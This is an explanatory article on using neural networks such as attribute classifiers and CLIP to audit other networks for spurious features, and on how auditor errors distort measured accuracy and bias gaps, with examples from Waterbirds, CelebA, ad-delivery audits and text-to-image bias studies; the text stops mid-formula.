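# Using neural networks to audit other neural networks for spurious features, and the problem of who checks the checker

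## What does it mean for one neural network to audit another?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Its programmers do not write its rules and mostly cannot read them afterwards, so anyone who wants to know whether it relies on something irrelevant has to test it. When one neural network audits another, the auditor does part of this testing on the other network, called the target model. The auditor is also a trained network, and it labels, finds or judges properties of the target model's inputs, outputs or internal computations.

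Such audits address an old worry in machine learning, that a network may rely on spurious features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals see more of it than others.

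### The bird classifier

A simpler running example is a classifier that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for this task, called Waterbirds, in which the background is a spurious feature. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, either ocean and lake or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land backgrounds.

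The image background here is a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, since a gull in a forest is still a gull. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious attribute, such as classifying any bird with water behind it as a waterbird. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a shortcut does well on test data of the same kind as the training data and fails only when the data change, so an ordinary test will not expose it.

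The two bird labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Each group contains the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts, and *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) gives the test counts for the mismatched groups. The matched test groups are the same size as the mismatched ones by construction.

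| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 642 |

Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a model that got all waterbirds on land wrong and every other bird right would still score 98.8% on data with the same mix. The usual measure of damage in this field is worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Another, which they stopped after one pass through the training data, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group.

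Averages from different papers are hard to compare. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four test groups by their share of the training data, while Roder and Schweighofer take a plain average over the test images. Their own run of standard training reached 93.6% accuracy on average and 74.9% on the worst group. When they left the 240 mismatched images out of training, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%, so those few counterexamples had greatly improved accuracy.

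Networks can learn spurious features from ordinary photographs as well as from composite images. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset of about two hundred thousand photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Researchers commonly train a model on it to predict blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on its worst group.

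### What a model without the shortcut would do

People who repair such a model may say that they have decorrelated the background from the label. It can matter a good deal whether they are right: *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses Waterbirds to illustrate a licensing scheme in which applicants must supply statistical evidence that their predictions do not rely on the background. But the claim needs a definition before anyone can audit it. A reasonable one is that, among birds of one class, the model's decisions no longer vary with the background. Write y for the true label, a for the background and ŷ for the model's decision. Then

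P(ŷ = waterbird | y, a = water) = P(ŷ = waterbird | y, a = land)

has to hold for landbirds and for waterbirds separately. The restriction to one class matters. Across all the training images even a perfect classifier's decisions go with the background, because the birds do.

With only two labels, the equation reduces to equal accuracy on both backgrounds within each class. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, turn this comparison into a score. They divide the accuracy on a class's images that have the attribute by the accuracy on those that lack it, take the absolute value of the logarithm, and scale the result to between 0 and 1. Accuracies of 90% and 60% give about 0.38, and equal accuracies give 0. They compute the score on the training images, so it works only while the model still makes mistakes on them. The standard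 model of Sagawa and colleagues classified essentially every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones, so it would have scored about 0 even though it still relied on its shortcut.

A stricter test keeps the bird, swaps the background and checks whether the model's decision changes. Roder and Schweighofer aim for this kind of invariance by training on birds pasted over randomly chosen scenes. The two tests can disagree because a model could be right about 90% of landbirds on either background but misclassify different birds on each.

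A gap in accuracy between groups does not always come from the background. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe how a model might do badly on landbirds over water because it uses the whole scene, because it uses one object in the scene, such as a ship, or because birds over water tend to be in flight and so look smaller. They also trained models on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird from 50% to 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21 as the match rose, which is strong evidence that the correlation reduces accuracy. But the models still got nearly a fifth of the worst group wrong at 50%, where there is no correlation to learn.

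### Why people turn to a second network

Comparing groups requires knowing the background of every image. The experimenters who made Waterbirds chose the backgrounds, so they already know them. For most other datasets, someone has to look at each image and label it. *Fairness GAN* (2018) reports that labeling CelebA's 202,599 images took 50 paid participants and three months, and produced over eight million labels. A developer who later wants to check an attribute outside the 40 already labeled has to pay for another round.

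Often nobody knows which attribute to label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes the standard benchmarks for presupposing that the groups and features are known. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) screened a well-known collection of skin-lesion images and found that the most worrying attribute was the source of an image, ahead of skin tone and of rulers in the picture. As far as they knew, no one had documented this before. But they could screen only attributes that somebody had recorded.

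### Four jobs for an auditor

An auditing network can label a known attribute, propose unknown ones, judge the target model's outputs, or read its internal representations. These tasks require different networks and go wrong in different ways.

Labelling is the simplest of them. Someone already suspects that the background is a spurious feature, and the auditor labels every image "land" or "water". A label assigned by a model instead of a person is called a pseudo-label. The auditor can be a classifier trained for the purpose, which may need little hand labelling. Roder and Schweighofer needed patch-by-patch labels for only 287 images to train a network that separates bird from background in the rest. The auditor can also be a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together, which may need no hand labels.

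CLIP is the VLM that comes up most often. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a piece of text. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N image-text pairs with every text in the batch, which makes N × N comparisons. It then adjusts both networks to make the N true pairs similar and all the others dissimilar. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so a single step involves more than a billion comparisons. The procedure doesn't define what a background is, so whatever CLIP can do with "water" or "forest" comes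 from learning which texts tend to go with which images.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use CLIP to label the background of the birds. They write one description for each possible value, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and give each image the description that lies closest to it. If the two similarities are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the first description is

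e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ))

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply a small difference in similarity tips the balance. Checking for another attribute costs a few more words of text, which is most of the appeal, though the accuracy of the labels varies a good deal from one dataset to the next. Waterbirds also has a quirk of its own here. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that the images are synthetic, and that a multimodal model may make mistakes on them because they look odd and not because of any spurious correlation.

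Zheng and colleagues propose attributes that nobody has listed by having a VLM describe every training image and then collecting the nouns and adjectives. A bird photograph might yield "tree branch", which becomes a candidate attribute. They then score the candidates to find those that affect the target model's accuracy. The descriptions can be wrong, and they give the example of a lemon on a tree described as a yellow bird. They think such errors do little harm to their method for repairing the classifier, but description errors seem more serious for an audit, because a property that the descriptions leave out never gets a score.

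Judging outputs becomes useful when the target model produces more than a one-word label. The auditor is usually a language model that grades the target's outputs, called a language-model judge. Suppose the bird classifier also wrote a sentence explaining each decision. A judge could check thousands of these explanations and flag every one that cites the sea. But an explanation may not match how the classifier reached its decision.

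The remaining job is to read the target model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an image on the way to a decision. The tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as "water background" from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model acts on it takes a further experiment. Probes can also pick up the wrong feature. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that when researchers used randomly drawn examples to look for a "background" direction in such representations, the directions they found tracked features of the birds. To find the background itself, they had to compare landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and do the same for waterbirds.

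### How good is the auditor?

Two numbers describe an auditor that labels a yes-or-no attribute. Take "water background" as the positive case. Sensitivity is the share of true water backgrounds that the auditor labels "water", and specificity is the share of true land backgrounds that it labels "land". Now imagine a bad auditor that ignores the background entirely and assigns "water" whenever the bird is a waterbird. On the Waterbirds training images it would produce these counts:

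| | Background is water | Background is land |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor assigns "water" | 1,057 (true positives) | 56 (false positives) |
| Auditor assigns "land" | 184 (false negatives) | 3,498 (true negatives) |

Its sensitivity is 1,057 / (1,057 + 184), or 85%. Its specificity is 3,498 / (3,498 + 56), or 98%, and its overall accuracy is 95%. Averaging sensitivity and specificity, as *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* does in one of its comparisons, gives 92%. Despite these rates, the auditor is useless because it labels every waterbird "water". The group of waterbirds on land therefore comes out empty, and nobody can measure the target model's accuracy on that group. The fault shows up only when the rates are calculated separately for each class of bird. Among landbirds, this auditor's sensitivity is 0 out of 184.

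Real networks can behave in much the same way. Pavlak and colleagues invented an image artefact and randomly labelled skin-lesion images as containing it, varying how strongly the label correlated with malignancy. None of the images contained the artefact, but networks trained to detect it scored well above chance when the correlation was reasonably strong, because they could infer the label from signs of malignancy.

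Suppose an auditor finds that the bird classifier does equally well on land and water backgrounds. The finding's reliability depends on the auditor's sensitivity and specificity in each class, and measuring those requires images whose background is already known. That knowledge may come from another model or from people, and both make errors. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled the same 1,000 faces and disagreed on 101 of them about blond hair and on 23 about whether the person was male. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three species labeled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset should be labeled as landbirds. One can check the people with more people, or the second model with a third, but this leads to a regress,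 because each new checker needs checking too. Even a formal proof about the classifier would rest on somebody's definition of what counts as background.

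## What goes wrong when an attribute classifier has learned the same shortcut as the model it checks?

In the standard audit, a developer trains a classifier, called the auditor, to recognise the attribute (such as water or land behind a bird) on images with labelled backgrounds. The developer then runs the auditor on the target model's test images, which have bird labels but no background labels. Finally, the developer splits each class of bird by the auditor's pseudo-labels and compares the target's accuracy on the two parts.

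The auditor can learn the shortcut from its own training data. If birds and backgrounds are as closely correlated there as in Waterbirds, a network that uses only the bird to predict the background will do almost as well in training as one that uses the scenery. So while the target learns to predict the bird from the background, the auditor may learn the same correlation in reverse.

The networks that Pavlak and colleagues trained to detect a non-existent artefact are the extreme case. The researchers caught the problem by measuring how much information the networks' predictions carried about the artefact among images with the same diagnosis, and found an amount indistinguishable from zero. The test seems to miss little when an attribute is present. When the researchers added progressively weaker random noise to images, the test still registered noise so faint that the networks could only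 partly detect it.

Correlated attributes can also make an audit find a shortcut that the target does not have. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data the network learned to ignore colour, and its answers stayed the same when they recoloured the bars. But TCAV, a method that looks for human concepts in a network's internal representation, gave colour the highest possible importance score, 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class was probably responsible, since TCAV gave colour a score of zero when they balanced the colours.

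### The same 30 mistakes, three different gaps

In a hypothetical test set of 200 waterbird images, 100 have water backgrounds and 100 have land backgrounds. The target is right on 95 of the images on water and 60 of those on land, so the true accuracy gap is 35 points. The auditor labels every water background correctly but labels 30 of the land backgrounds "water", so its own accuracy is 85%. A developer who relies on it will compare 130 images labelled "water" with 70 labelled "land", and the measured gap will depend on which 30 images the auditor mislabelled.

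| How the target does on the 30 mislabelled images | Accuracy on images labelled "water" | Accuracy on images labelled "land" | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 right, 12 wrong (errors unrelated) | 113/130 = 86.9% | 42/70 = 60.0% | 26.9 points |
| All 30 wrong | 95/130 = 73.1% | 60/70 = 85.7% | −12.6 points |
| All 30 right | 125/130 = 96.2% | 30/70 = 42.9% | 53.3 points |

If the auditor's errors are unrelated to the target's, the 30 mislabeled land images should resemble the other land images, and the target should get about 60% of them right. Mixing them into the "water" images makes the accuracy gap between land and water look smaller. If the target gets all 30 wrong, the auditor has moved most of the target's failures out of the "land" images, and the target appears to do better on land than on water. If the target gets all 30 right, the gap looks one and a half times as large as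 it is.

Each mislabelled image that the target gets right instead of wrong adds 2.2 points to the measured gap. If the target gets 6 right and 24 wrong, the measured gap is half a point, so the developer would clear a model whose true gap is 35 points.

The auditor has 100% sensitivity and 70% specificity in every row of the table. Calculating these rates class by class exposes an auditor that only looks at the bird, but it does not help here because the rates are already for waterbirds alone. The developer also needs to know whether the auditor's errors fall on the images the target model misclassifies.

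A shared shortcut can easily exaggerate the measured gap rather than hide it, even though the same feature misleads both networks. Suppose both networks treat a bluish picture as a picture of water, and the image shows a gull in a bamboo forest at dusk. The auditor labels the background "water". The target also responds as if there were water, so it answers "waterbird", which happens to be right. Mistakes of this kind fall on images that the target gets right and push the measured gap towards 53 points. The developer would be right that the target has a shortcut, but would misjudge its size and attribute it to the background instead of the colour.

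The gap shrinks or reverses when the same images are hard for both networks. An auditor might default to the label "water" whenever a picture is dark or blurred, and the target might often misclassify those same pictures.

High accuracy still limits how wrong the measured gap can be. If the auditor mislabelled 5 land images instead of 30, it would be 97.5% accurate, and the measured gap could only lie between 27.3 and 37.3 points.

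### A more accurate auditor can give a worse estimate

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, worked out when an audit of this kind can be trusted. They consider a developer who has one dataset with labels and another with attributes, but none with both. They measure bias as the gap within one class, here the waterbirds.

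Their main assumption is that, for images with the same bird label and the same true background, the auditor's label is statistically independent of the target's decision. Let g₁ be the share of land images that the auditor labels "water", and g₂ the share of water images that it labels "land". When the two groups are the same size,

measured gap = γ × true gap, where γ = |1 − g₁ − g₂| / (1 − (g₁ − g₂)²)

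In the worked example, g₁ is 0.3 and g₂ is 0, so γ is 0.7/0.91, or 0.769, and the measured gap is 0.769 × 35, or 26.9 points, as shown in the table. Since γ never exceeds 1, an audit that meets the condition understates the gap on average. When g₁ and g₂ add up to 1, the auditor's labels carry no information about the background and the measured gap is zero.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for a given number of errors and groups of equal size, the best auditor makes its errors as unevenly as possible. If the auditor in the example had made 15 mistakes on each background instead of 30 on land, γ would have fallen to 0.7 and the measured gap to 24.5 points. When all the errors fall on land images, every image labelled "land" does show land, so one of the two groups being compared contains no mislabelled images. Someone who picked an auditor because it erred equally often on both groups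 would therefore get a slightly worse measurement.

Independence is plausible when the auditor and the target use different information, or when the auditor's errors are random, as in some crowdsourced labels. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on 2,883 English and German footballers. The target used a player's age and rating to predict whether he earned more than the median wage, while the auditor predicted his nationality from his name. A name reveals little about age or rating, and they confirmed that independence roughly held. The true gap averaged 14 points, and the auditor's estimate was off by an average of 8.3 points. Dividing by a value of γ estimated from 250 players of known nationality cut the error to 4.6 points. Image audits usually lack this separation because both networks use the same pixels as input.

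Without independence almost anything can happen. Awasthi and colleagues prove that even the best possible attribute classifier, one that always picks the likelier attribute given its inputs, can report a gap of 100 points for a target that has none. The bluish pictures show how. Suppose the target answers "waterbird" exactly when a picture is bluish, and that among waterbirds bluish pictures are as common on land as on water. The target then does equally well on both backgrounds. Among landbirds, however, blue does go with water, so across the whole dataset blue is the best clue the auditor has. It labels bluish pictures "water". Now the target is right on every waterbird labelled "water" and wrong on every waterbird labelled "land". (Among the landbirds this target would have a real gap, but the theorem concerns one class.)

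A better analysis of the same outputs would not fix the audit. Unless the target is already as accurate as any classifier could be, Awasthi and colleagues can construct two populations where the true gap is 0 in one and 100 points in the other, yet each network behaves the same in both. An auditor needs examples with both the label and the true attribute to tell the two populations apart.

They also compared seven auditors on UCI Adult, a standard dataset of census records. The target was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each auditor inferred gender from the other columns. The target correctly identified different shares of the men and women who earned that much, and the true gap was 11.49 percentage points.

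| Auditor | Accuracy on gender | Measured gap (true: 11.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 12.43 |
| Logistic regression, all columns | 84.29% | 14.50 |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 20.45 |
| Logistic regression, five columns | 83.43% | 13.52 |
| Logistic regression, four columns | 83.43% | 14.54 |
| Small neural network | 83.35% | 10.25 |
| Logistic regression, three columns | 82.68% | 12.00 |

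The least accurate auditor came closest to the true gap, while the third most accurate estimated a gap nearly twice the true size. Six of the seven overestimated it, although independent errors should make it look smaller. This fits a check by Awasthi and colleagues, who found that independence clearly fails on this dataset. The target and the auditors mostly use the same columns, so they can easily make related mistakes. Dividing by γ, which had helped with the footballers, made the estimate worse here.

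The table is weaker evidence against accuracy as a measure of an auditor than it may look. All seven accuracies lie within two points of one another, and all come from one dataset and one target. A much more accurate auditor would leave less room for error, as in the example with 5 mislabelled images. But a developer choosing between auditors at 83% and 84% learns very little from those figures.

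### Where the auditor draws the line

Attribute classifiers also audit networks that generate images. These networks have no accuracy to compare, so the audit counts how often an attribute appears in their output.

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether generators show an attribute more or less often than their training images do. Using CelebA and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, they trained two kinds of generator that take no text prompt: diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and a BigGAN, an older type. They generated 10,000 images at each checkpoint and audited them with an image classifier fine-tuned on the datasets' own labels. Its accuracy averaged 91.7% on CelebA's attributes and 90.5% on DeepFashion's.

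To limit the effect of the auditor's mistakes, they applied it to both the generated images and real validation images and compared the two predicted frequencies. This is sensible, but the mistakes cancel only if the auditor makes them equally often on both sets.

The average shift fell as low as 0.71 percentage points for CelebA attributes such as eyeglasses and hats, but never below 3.25 for attributes such as smiling, youth and a big nose. The corresponding figures for DeepFashion were 0.98 and 4.73.

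Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the auditor's decision boundary. The auditor gives every image a score and counts the attribute as present above a threshold t. If the generator's images score slightly higher than real ones, by an amount δ, the measured frequency rises by the share of images whose scores would otherwise lie between t − δ and t. Hardly any scores lie in that range for glasses, which are usually either clearly present or clearly absent, but many do for smiling, because slight smiles are common. Suppose δ is half a unit. If about 10% of images fall within each unit of score near the threshold, the measured frequency rises by 5 percentage points, but if only 0.5% do, it rises by 0.25 points. The same small change in the generator can therefore look like a substantial bias in smiling but be barely detectable in glasses.

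The study repeated its analysis with an auditor built on a different type of network. The average shifts were similar, which the study takes as a sign that its findings do not depend too much on the choice of classifier. Three attributes, including blond hair, moved between the stable and the sensitive category. The agreement is some evidence that the type of network did not drive the results, but it cannot rule out a problem with the labels, because both auditors learned from the same ones. If blond hair and make-up go together in those labels, both auditors could have learned the same shortcut.

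### Auditing advertisements with inferred race

Audits with legal stakes already rely on inferred attributes. In 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice and agreed to reduce bias in how it delivers ads for housing, jobs and credit. Outside auditors usually cannot see the race of the people who receive an ad, and only a few US states record race in their public voter lists. Auditors can instead infer race with BISG, a statistical method that uses surnames and addresses. Its errors affect an audit in the same way a neural network's would.

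*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) examines how these errors affect tests that compare a pair of ads. The auditor picks two ads that a biased algorithm would deliver differently, then runs them at the same time for the same audience. If Black users make up a smaller share of one ad's viewers than of the other's, the auditor attributes the skew to the platform's algorithm, because market conditions affect both ads alike.

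Imana and colleagues estimated BISG's error rates on a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black. They then proved that, under their assumptions, such errors always make a real skew look smaller and cannot create one where none exists.

The measured skew can be much smaller than the true one. Suppose one ad reaches Black users at 74% of the normal rate and White users at 126%, while the other reaches everyone equally. Black users then make up 37% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the second's, a skew of 13 points. With the North Carolina error rates, the paper's formulas give a measured skew of only about 4 points. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 see an ad, the test missed true skews of roughly 4 to 13 points that it would have detected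 if users' race were known. Larger audiences and a stricter threshold for assigning race narrowed this range.

These results come from simulated ads and real error rates, not from live campaigns. They also assume that the algorithm responds to people's true race and that its skew is unrelated to BISG's mistakes, which is much like the independence condition of Awasthi and colleagues. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that Meta's delivery system uses rich behavioural data, which probably tracks true race better than a surname and an address do. But a delivery algorithm that also relied on neighbourhood would share a shortcut with BISG. Both would treat a Black resident of a mostly White district as White, and the measured skew could then exceed the true one. Before their analysis, Imana and colleagues had expected that errors could either raise or lower the measured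 skew. They cite work by Rieke and colleagues on Uber users, in which inferred race sometimes understated disparities and sometimes overstated them, but could still help find their direction.

### Do audits of text-to-image models depend on the classifier?

Audits of text-to-image models usually give a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a CEO", generate many pictures and have a classifier count the men and women. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared seven such classifiers with human annotators. They had three models generate 20 images each for 100 prompts, 6,000 images in all, and two annotators labelled each image. For each prompt, they divided the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women by their total, then averaged the results to get a bias score between 0 and 1.

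None of the seven classifiers reproduced the human score. CLIP was the best at telling the gender of a clearly visible person, but its bias score was seven times as far from the human score as that of FairFace, a classifier built for faces. This is because CLIP also assigned a gender in the roughly 12% of images where the annotators could not tell, for instance because there was no face or more than one person. When Lyu and colleagues ran face detection before CLIP and filtered out pictures with several people, the result came within 0.47% to 1.23% of the human score.

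A variant that throws out images on which CLIP is less than 90% confident did much worse. It discarded 81% of the clear images and overstated one model's bias by 27%. Part of the overstatement may come from having fewer images per prompt. Because random samples are rarely split exactly evenly, a generator that produced men and women with equal probability would still have an average bias score of about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt, and about 0.38 with 4.

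Race labels vary more between classifiers than gender labels do. In *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), FairFace and CLIP both classified gender perfectly on the test images, but FairFace was about 93% accurate on race and CLIP about 85%. FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino, so a generator that produced only White faces like these would appear to produce 42% Latino faces. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino counts alone, and it also reports its main results under FairFace and another VLM.

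*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a tool that experts use to look for biases in small sets of generated images. To check 20 suspected biases, the researchers generated 50 new images for each and classified them with FairFace. Most of the tendencies towards women that the experts had noticed did not reappear, and the new images leaned towards men instead. The change of classifier may not explain the reversal, because the images were also new and FairFace could label only those with visible faces.

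Other audits found close agreement. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares FairFace, CLIP and a third classifier, DeepFace, on 1,832 generated faces. The prompts asked for a particular race and gender, which the researchers took as the correct answer. By that measure, FairFace and CLIP were 95% to 96% accurate on race, DeepFace was 88% accurate, and all three mostly agreed with one another. These faces were probably easier to classify than the more ambiguous ones that neutral prompts produce. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which looks for demographic bias in generated objects, the bias scores from different VLMs correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 for cars generated by one model and at 0.77 to 0.82 for cups generated by another. Correlations that high suggest that the VLMs mostly agree on where the bias is greatest, but they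 could still disagree on how large it is.

Whether a conclusion holds despite classifier errors depends largely on the size of the effect. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that its attractiveness classifier was wrong on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones. That imbalance alone could easily produce a modest difference between the sexes. The researchers argue that the race and age disparities are too large for classification error alone to explain.

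*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) makes a similar argument. The audit used only DeepFace, which labelled 76.4% of the people in the images as men. One author reviewed 50 of the 8,100 images and agreed with 48 of the labels. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. But even if every error were a woman labelled as a man, men would still make up 62% of the people in the images. This argument fails for individual occupations, which have fewer images and closer splits. In 16 of the 80 combinations of occupation and model, the result was within 9.8 points of an even split, and the researchers treat those results as indicative only.

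## How well do vision-language models label spurious attributes without training?

An attribute classifier needs training images with labelled backgrounds. A VLM such as CLIP can label backgrounds zero-shot, using only a description in words and no training for the task.

CLIP represents each image and each of the developer's text prompts, such as "a photo with a water background" or "a photo with a land background", as a list of numbers called an embedding. Each image's pseudo-label is the prompt with the closest embedding. Together with the bird labels, the pseudo-labels split the images into four groups. The developer can then retrain the target model with extra weight on the groups where it does badly, or audit it by measuring its accuracy on each group and reporting the lowest figure.

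Most of the research is about retraining. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, call their version Prompting for Robustness. They train a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings and leave CLIP itself unchanged. Their training method is group DRO, which comes from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. It looks for the classifier f that has the lowest loss on its worst group:

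min_f max_G E[ℓ(f(x), y) | (x, y) in G]

Here ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y, and G runs over the groups. Sagawa and colleagues used the true groups, while Setlur and colleagues used groups assigned by CLIP. On Waterbirds, training with the CLIP groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 93.2% with the true groups and 70.7% with ordinary training on the same embeddings.

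Results were similar on text, where Llama-2 language models did the labelling. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is the gender, religion or race the comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy was 77.8% with pseudo-labels and 80.2% with true ones. In MNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words like "no" and "never". Worst-group accuracy was 81.3% with pseudo-labels and 81.5% with true ones.

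### Is the background easier to recognise than the bird?

CLIP does badly on the bird task because the background causes it to make the same kind of mistakes as a classifier with a shortcut. But it labels the background itself well, and the method relies on this. The table gives zero-shot worst-group accuracies from Setlur and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues, whose bird and forest prompts came up earlier.

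| Dataset | Source | Class | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Setlur and colleagues | 59.4% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | Setlur and colleagues | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| CivilComments | Setlur and colleagues | 59.3% | 86.7% |
| MNLI | Setlur and colleagues | 76.5% | 92.4% |
| Waterbirds | Jiang and colleagues | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | Jiang and colleagues | 82.9% | 97.1% |
| MetaShift | Jiang and colleagues | 90.8% | 85.3% |

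(The two CelebA rows may not be comparable. Setlur and colleagues describe their task as predicting gender with hair colour as the spurious attribute, which reverses the usual set-up.)

Asking the model to ignore the attribute raised its score by nine points on CelebA and two on Waterbirds, but lowered it by six on CivilComments.

Setlur and colleagues explain the finding by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer. They analyze this in a toy model where each image has a class y and an attribute c. Both are either +1 or −1, and they agree with probability p. The image contains a copy of y with random noise of size σ added, an exact copy of c, and some irrelevant noise. Each caption names either the class or the attribute.

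If birds and backgrounds nearly always agree, the pictures captioned "waterbird" are nearly the same as those captioned "water". Setlur and colleagues prove that the best linear text encoder then gives both captions the same embedding. The noisier the cue to the bird, the more weight the image encoder puts on the background, so the model relies on the background to label the bird. With enough noise, its bird labels are worse than random in the groups where bird and background disagree, even with unlimited training data, while its background labels are almost always right.

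The theory describes at most a tendency in real CLIP models. If the two captions had the same embedding, CLIP would give the same answer to both questions. For a waterbird on land, exactly one of those answers would be right, so CLIP's accuracies on the bird and the background would add up to 100%. In the first row of the table, they add up to at least 150% in the group where CLIP does worst on the bird, so CLIP must separate the two ideas to a fair extent.

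The theory also gives only limited justification for an audit, because its toy model assumes that the attribute is perfectly visible in every image. The model can explain why CLIP labels an obvious background well, but it gives no reason to expect good labels for a faint or ambiguous attribute.

The MetaShift row goes against the general claim. The task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. CLIP did better on the animal than on the setting, though a smaller version did about equally well on both. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not come from the same images, but it suggests a simpler explanation for the image datasets, namely that CLIP is good at labeling whatever is easy to see and has a common name. Captions often include words like "cat" or "forest" but rarely "landbird".

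The two Waterbirds rows also differ by almost 19 points in how well CLIP labels the same backgrounds. The prompts were different, which may be the reason. A developer who reads that CLIP "can label backgrounds" should check which prompts and images were used.

### Pseudo-labels against true labels

Three other methods also repair a classifier without human labels for the spurious attribute in the training images. They use the pseudo-labels quite differently, and the difference matters more than one might expect.

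Debiased prompt tuning, the method of Jiang and colleagues, keeps CLIP fixed and adjusts only the prompts that describe the classes, by replacing their opening words with trainable numbers. Before normalising within each class, it gives the images in a group g the weight

w_g ∝ (1/N_g) · exp(η(1 − p_g))

where N_g is the number of images in the group, p_g is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct class there, and η is a constant. Images count for more if their group is small or the classifier does badly on it.

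*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) presents TIE*, a method that requires no training. It tries to subtract the background from each image's embedding. If CLIP labels the background "water", TIE* scales the embedding of the water prompt to a unit vector v. It then replaces the image embedding h with h − λv, where λ is the average projection onto v of the embeddings of images with that label. CLIP classifies the bird from the new embedding. TIE does the same with true background labels, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of labelling errors.

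Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, train a deliberately biased classifier and look at its mistakes instead of asking CLIP about the background. If a classifier relies on the background, the images it gets wrong should mostly be those where the bird and background don't match. The idea is old, and its simple form works badly. When Jiang and colleagues treated the mistakes of an ordinary classifier as the minority group, the resulting background labels had a worst-group accuracy of 16.1% on Waterbirds.

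Zhu and colleagues make the classifier more biased. They take the embeddings of the class names, stack them as the rows of a matrix Z, and multiply each image embedding by

Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

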